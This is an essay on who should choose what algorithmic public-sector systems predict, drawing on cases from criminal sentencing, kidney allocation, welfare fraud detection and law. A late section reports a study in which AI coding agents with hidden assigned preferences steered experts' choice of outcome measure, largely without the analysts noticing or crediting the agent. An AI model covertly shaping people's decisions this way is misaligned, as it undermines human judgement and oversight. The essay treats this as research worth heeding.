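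Jessica Eaglin's *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017) examines the choices behind the tools that American judges use to assess risk at sentencing. Developers decide which data to collect and where, what counts as recidivism, and which facts about a person to consider. Then they, or whoever packages the tool, divide the results into categories such as low and high risk. Eaglin argues that setting these categories means deciding how much risk society should tolerate, and that developers take all of these steps without guidance from law. They also have a reason to prefer data that is cheap and easy to get, even if it fits badly with a state's sentencing policy. Statistical tests can show that a tool separates people who are later arrested from people who aren't, but Eaglin points out that they can't show whether that serves the aims of a sentence.

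### What the First Step Act left open

A legislature can give developers more guidance. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 7* explains that the First Step Act, a 2018 US law, requires the Attorney General to develop a system that classifies federal prisoners as having a minimum, low, medium or high risk of committing another crime. Congress therefore chose what the system would assess and how many categories it would use. It left the Justice Department to decide which recorded event to use as the measure of reoffending and where to set the boundaries between categories.

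The department's tool, PATTERN, counts a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release. It could have counted only new convictions, which would have left out people who were arrested but not convicted.

Prisoners can earn at least 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes, or about 240 days over two years. Those in the minimum and low categories can normally use the credit to leave prison earlier, while those in the medium and high categories normally need a warden to approve an exception. Two prisoners who took the same courses can therefore leave prison months apart because their scores differ by a single point.

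After public comment, the department dropped two of the tool's inputs in January 2020, including age at first arrest or conviction, but kept the target. People outside a project seem to find it easier to object to an input than to a target, as the Douglas County caseworkers did.

### Expertise

Experts have an obvious claim to choose the measure. They know which records are reliable, which outcomes a model can predict and what went wrong in earlier systems. Few legislators would know that requiring more frequent hearings can raise the rate of missed ones. The history of kidney transplants in the United States, which David Robinson tells in *Voices in the Code* (2022), shows the extent of the experts' claim.

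In the 2000s, a committee made up mostly of transplant specialists wanted to change the system for allocating kidneys, which relied heavily on waiting time. Its early proposal relied instead on "life years from transplant", the extra years a patient could expect to live with a new kidney rather than on dialysis. Like the British liver score, this measures benefit, and the specialists had good data for it.

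The calculation counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant, because life on dialysis is harder. Suppose patient P would live 20 years with a transplant and 14 on dialysis, and patient Q would live 12 years with a transplant and 5 on dialysis. If every year counts the same, P gains 6 years and Q gains 7, so Q comes first. If a year on dialysis counts as 0.8, P gains 20 − 11.2 = 8.8 years and Q gains 12 − 4 = 8, so P comes first. Patients on dialysis know more than doctors about what a year of it is worth, even though doctors know more than most people about what it does to the body.

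The bigger dispute was about age. Younger people generally have more years to gain, so older patients would have received far fewer kidneys. Patients and doctors objected at public meetings, and some argued that people who had waited for years had a claim to a kidney that a survival estimate didn't account for. The committee dropped the proposal. Federal officials later warned that a different plan, which matched donors and recipients by age, could violate age discrimination law.

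The kidney allocation system that began in 2014 is a compromise. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival, and waiting time matters most for the rest. The transplant network also began counting waiting time from a patient's first day of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to list them. The compromise probably produces fewer extra years of life than the original proposal would have. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much fairness to older patients matters, a question on which transplant surgeons have no special authority.

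Experts could reply that the committee still needed them to predict what each version would do. Robinson gives these forecasts much of the credit, because people could see how many kidneys each age group would receive before they took a side. But the process took about ten years, and professionals did most of the talking. It also covered only patients already on a waiting list, so people whom no doctor had referred for a transplant gained nothing from it.

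### Legislation

If the choice is about values, elected representatives seem the right people to make it, because they debate in public, they answer to everyone and voters can remove them. Partnership on AI applies this reasoning to the thresholds that determine how many people a court detains, and holds that such questions "cannot and should not be answered by toolmakers alone".

Legislators vote on broad terms, and someone else fills in the details that decide cases. Congress voted for a tool that predicts recidivism, and the choice between measuring it by arrest or by conviction came later. But a mistake in a more detailed statute would be slow to correct. Allegheny County could drop its re-referral model once staff saw what was wrong with it. If state law had made re-referral the target, the county would have had to wait for an amendment.

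California's Senate Bill 10, passed in 2018, would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments and set up a panel to decide which probabilities counted as low, medium and high risk. Opponents forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. The result had democratic authority, but it's hard to say what it authorized. The bail industry opposed the law because it would have ended cash bail, while some civil rights groups opposed it because of the risk tools. Voters could only approve or reject the law, so they couldn't choose a better target for the assessments.

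### Agency discretion

Agencies choose most targets. The usual justification is that legislators set a general aim and leave the agency to work out the means. Agency staff know the programme and can change course quickly, and an elected official can overrule them. On this view, a county that picks a target is making the same kind of decision as when it designs a form or sets an inspection schedule.

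Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, describe a case that does not fit this comparison well. A tool in Santa Clara County, California, uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services the most in the next year, so that they can be offered permanent housing first. Its creators called it "a fair, objective tool for triage".

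There are decent reasons to give priority to homeless people who cost the county a lot. They are often very ill, and the savings from housing them could pay to house others. But a young person who costs little this year may suffer, and cost, much more over a lifetime. Women and immigrants may also cost less for reasons unrelated to their need for a home. Targeting high cost directly serves the county's interest in its own budget, but only partly serves its aim of helping homeless people. An agency that chooses its own target may not notice when it has favoured its own interest over its aim.

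Levy and colleagues also show how an agency can later deny responsibility for its choice. Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm that put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid-19 vaccines. The algorithm had followed the rules managers had given it, but the centre's personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm" that hadn't worked properly. Discretion is easier to defend when an official has signed a statement of what the system predicts and why, since that person can't later blame the software.

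### The people affected

People subject to a system have a strong claim to a say in it. They bear the consequences of a bad target, and they often know things the builders don't, such as why people miss hearings. Amsterdam tested this with a system called Smart Check, which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described in June 2025.

The city wanted to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. To do so fairly, it left nationality out of the inputs, chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and tested the model for bias. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. But when the city tried the system on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project.

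Amsterdam had also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. Members objected to the whole idea because they thought it treated people in need as suspects, but they had no power to stop the project. The city went ahead with the trial and ended it only when the results were poor. If the error rates had been equal, the council's objection would have been just as strong, and the city would presumably have continued.

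In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", where an organisation uses consultation to make a decision look legitimate without giving up any control over it. They also note that much participation is unpaid work. For example, a benefits claimant might spend evenings reading about bias metrics, which the city would pay a consultant to do.

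Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that broad public participation in decisions about AI is often the wrong goal. A city with an elected council already makes decisions democratically, so a second process may only duplicate it. Participation also takes time and money, which favours people who have both. Those who take part may focus on their own problem and overlook others. In Amsterdam, for example, the Participation Council didn't speak for taxpayers or future claimants, who also had a stake.

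These are good reasons not to let one advisory body decide everything, but weaker reasons to rely on elections alone, because people on welfare are a small minority of voters and hardly anyone votes on the design of a fraud model. The kidney case suggests a middle course, in which those affected can change a proposal before anyone builds it but don't have the final word.

Himmelreich's point about the burden of such processes matters more for small systems. A ten-year process may be reasonable for a national organ system, but a county deciding whom to text about a court date can't run one.

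### Reasons that everyone could accept

Reuben Binns offers a different standard in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), one that concerns the reasons for a choice more than who makes it. Binns argues that those who run an algorithmic system should be able to justify it, and the values built into it, in terms that all reasonable people could accept whatever their religion or moral outlook. Binns takes this standard from the idea of public reason in Rawls and others, which holds that rules binding on everyone need this kind of justification.

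Under this standard, a court couldn't justify a target by appealing to one religion's view of sin, or by pointing out that the arrest data were free. A county also couldn't defend a tool by saying that its workings were a trade secret, because that gives a defendant no reason at all.

Public reason is less helpful in choosing among the targets that remain. One official might want to predict any new arrest because all crime harms people, and another might want to predict only violence because jail is so harmful. Both reasons are public, and reasonable people accept both but still rank them differently. In the kidney dispute, "save the most years of life" and "respect those who have waited" would also both count as public reasons. An agency can therefore use public reason to work out what kind of defence it owes people, but someone still needs the authority to decide between two acceptable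 defences.

### Are these systems illegitimate by default?

Wang and colleagues doubt that any of these sources of authority is enough for most systems in use that predict an individual's future with machine learning and then base a decision on the prediction. They call such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and agencies should have to show that a system is justified before they use it, not that such systems should be banned. At present, campaigners have to show that a system does harm.

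Their case rests on seven objections. Three are familiar: predictions that don't lead to good decisions, targets that don't match the construct, and gaming. The other four are less familiar. The people a system scores may differ from those in its training data, and social outcomes are hard to predict. Adjusting the software can't fully remove differences in how well it performs for different groups. And an agency that gives people a real chance to challenge their scores loses much of the money it hoped to save.

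The authors reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found many examples of such systems and studied eight in detail. They found evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases, though some of it was only partial. Because they had picked particularly consequential systems, their findings show that the objections are common among prominent systems, but not how often they apply to the rest. For example, there might be no valid objection among the seven to a model that decides who gets a free lift to court.

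Several of the objections also apply to people. A judge deciding on bail predicts what a defendant will do, often badly and with no stated target. Wang and colleagues concede that officials who rely on human judgement don't have to state their goals even vaguely. They also discuss Johnson and Zhang's argument that ordinary bureaucratic rules are no better, because agencies rarely state a rule's goal precisely or test whether the rule works, and interest groups get favoured categories added.

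One argument for explicit targets is that people can contest them. In Santa Clara, anyone who learned that the tool predicted cost could work out who would lose and object. If caseworkers had simply housed whoever seemed most deserving, the same people might have lost without anyone being able to say why. Levy and colleagues similarly write that formalising a policy can make vague judgements concrete and give lawyers and campaigners something specific to challenge.

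The defence works only if people can find out what the target is, which Allegheny County's public description doesn't include. The defence also supports written rules at least as well as it supports predictions. A claimant can read a rule and see which condition they failed. Wang and colleagues point out that a points system a clerk can work out by hand is often about as accurate as a complicated model.

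The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The presumption determines who must give reasons, and a published target with an honest account of what it misses is among the first reasons an agency should give. But an agency can be open about a bad target. If a county announced that it would jail defendants based on their predicted risk of shoplifting, the public could see the flaw, yet defendants would stay in jail until someone with the authority to change the policy did so.

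Ben Green, a professor of information and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in the book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) that data science has to change if it is to improve society. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green favours a method centred on what a system does in the world over "algorithmic formalism", the way universities usually teach data science. *Algorithmic Realism* grew partly out of a project in Memphis to predict which properties needed investment. The city had no money to repair or demolish the properties, and the website the team had built soon stopped working.

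It's good advice to ask what a city will do with a prediction before arguing over what to predict, since a better target would not have helped Memphis. Someone still has to decide which effects count as an improvement. Green wants data scientists to promote social justice, but people disagree about what that requires as much as they disagree about public safety. Data scientists have no more authority to settle that disagreement than transplant surgeons had to settle the claims of older patients.

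### What the law requires

Legal duties about targets are mostly indirect. The law often makes a public body describe a system's purpose, and less often what it predicts.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare and criminal justice, to document what each system is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who used arrests as a measure of crime, for example, would have to record that assumption. This documentation goes to regulators, but a defendant has no general right to read it. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

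Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. An agency therefore cannot choose to make this kind of prediction, although a system that also uses objective facts linked to criminal activity can still be lawful.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check that European data protection law lets a person subject to a fully automated decision demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation should include what the score predicts. However, many public systems only advise an official, and whether the right covers them depends on how heavily the official relies on the score.

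In the United States, no general federal statute covers the choice of target. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before they use it, including its intended purpose and expected benefit. Agencies can waive the requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum doesn't bind state courts or counties, which run most of the American systems in the earlier sections. A few states have their own rules. Idaho, for example, has required since 2019 that the records used to build and validate a pretrial risk tool be open to the public, and companies can't withhold them as trade secrets. A defendant could therefore find out which arrests the developers had counted.

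The British government requires its departments to publish a record for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The template covers a tool's purpose, its outputs and the alternatives the department considered. The requirement is government policy, not an act of parliament, and has exemptions. Separately, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people the right to get information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement and to contest them.

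Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire about the system's likely impact and publish the results. Higher-impact systems also need outside review. The directive covers only federal bodies, so it doesn't apply to provincial courts or child welfare agencies.

None of these rules expressly requires a public body to compare its target with alternatives, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the hospital software. A public body could comply with all of them and never learn that a different target would have selected different people.

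### When a language model helps to choose

Analysts increasingly build these systems with an AI assistant, which can influence the choice of outcome measure before any official sees it. The best evidence is the Anthropic trial that Zhang and Coston cite, in which 92% of analysts chose the measure their assistant favoured.

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people with experience in causal inference and asked them to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. The case was an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The options for the outcome measure were crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A programme could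 easily do well on one and badly on the other.

The analysts didn't know that their agent had an assigned preference. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it had hidden instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Across the four decisions, analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time by chance, so 86% is consistent with 72% of choices following the agent and the rest being independent. For the outcome measure, the same calculation puts the share of choices that followed the agent at 84%.

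The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, which was whether the cooperative should expand the programme or end it. Directly arguing for that preference raised agreement by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the preferences assigned for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Choosing the measure apparently influenced the advice more than arguing for a conclusion did. That comparison was exploratory and rests on 50 people, so the exact figures could change a good deal in a larger trial.

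Asking the analysts wouldn't have revealed the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The findings call for some caution because both options were defensible, so accepting a suggestion wasn't a mistake, and people may take less care over an imaginary cooperative than over real families. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. A smaller study by Iqbal (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, is a little more reassuring. In it, 20 professionals did a data science task with an AI agent. Heavier delegation went with getting further through the task, but also with a higher risk of an invalid solution. The experts among them were more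 inclined to split the work into steps and check what the agent produced. But checking helps most when an answer is wrong, and an expert who checks "yield per hectare" will find no errors.

If thousands of agencies use the same few assistants, a slight bias in one of them toward a particular target could lead many counties to adopt it, even though no legislature or public meeting chose it. An agency can guard against this fairly easily by writing down its target and its reasons before anyone uses the assistant.

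Language models can also remove the need for a target. An official can describe in words what to look for, and the model sorts the cases without training on past outcomes. In June 2025, ProPublica reported on such a review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had written a program that used a language model to find contracts the department could cancel. The label for these contracts in the code was "munchable".

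Lavingia prompted the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark others as "munchable", including those for services that the department's own staff could easily provide. The model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and no information about what the staff could do. It also got the value of some contracts wrong, listing agreements worth thousands of dollars at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. Lavingia told the reporters that staff were meant to check the results, and that nobody should simply run the code and do what it recommended.

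Like the target in a trained system, the prompt turned the aim of cutting waste without hurting veterans into a test that a computer could apply. One engineer wrote it in a short time. ProPublica's reporters could read the wording and criticise it, which is harder with a model's learned weights. But a prompt comes with no labelled examples, so there is no error rate to inspect. To measure one, the department would have needed staff to agree on whether maintaining a machine used in cancer research counts as patient care, and then to judge a sample of contracts by hand.
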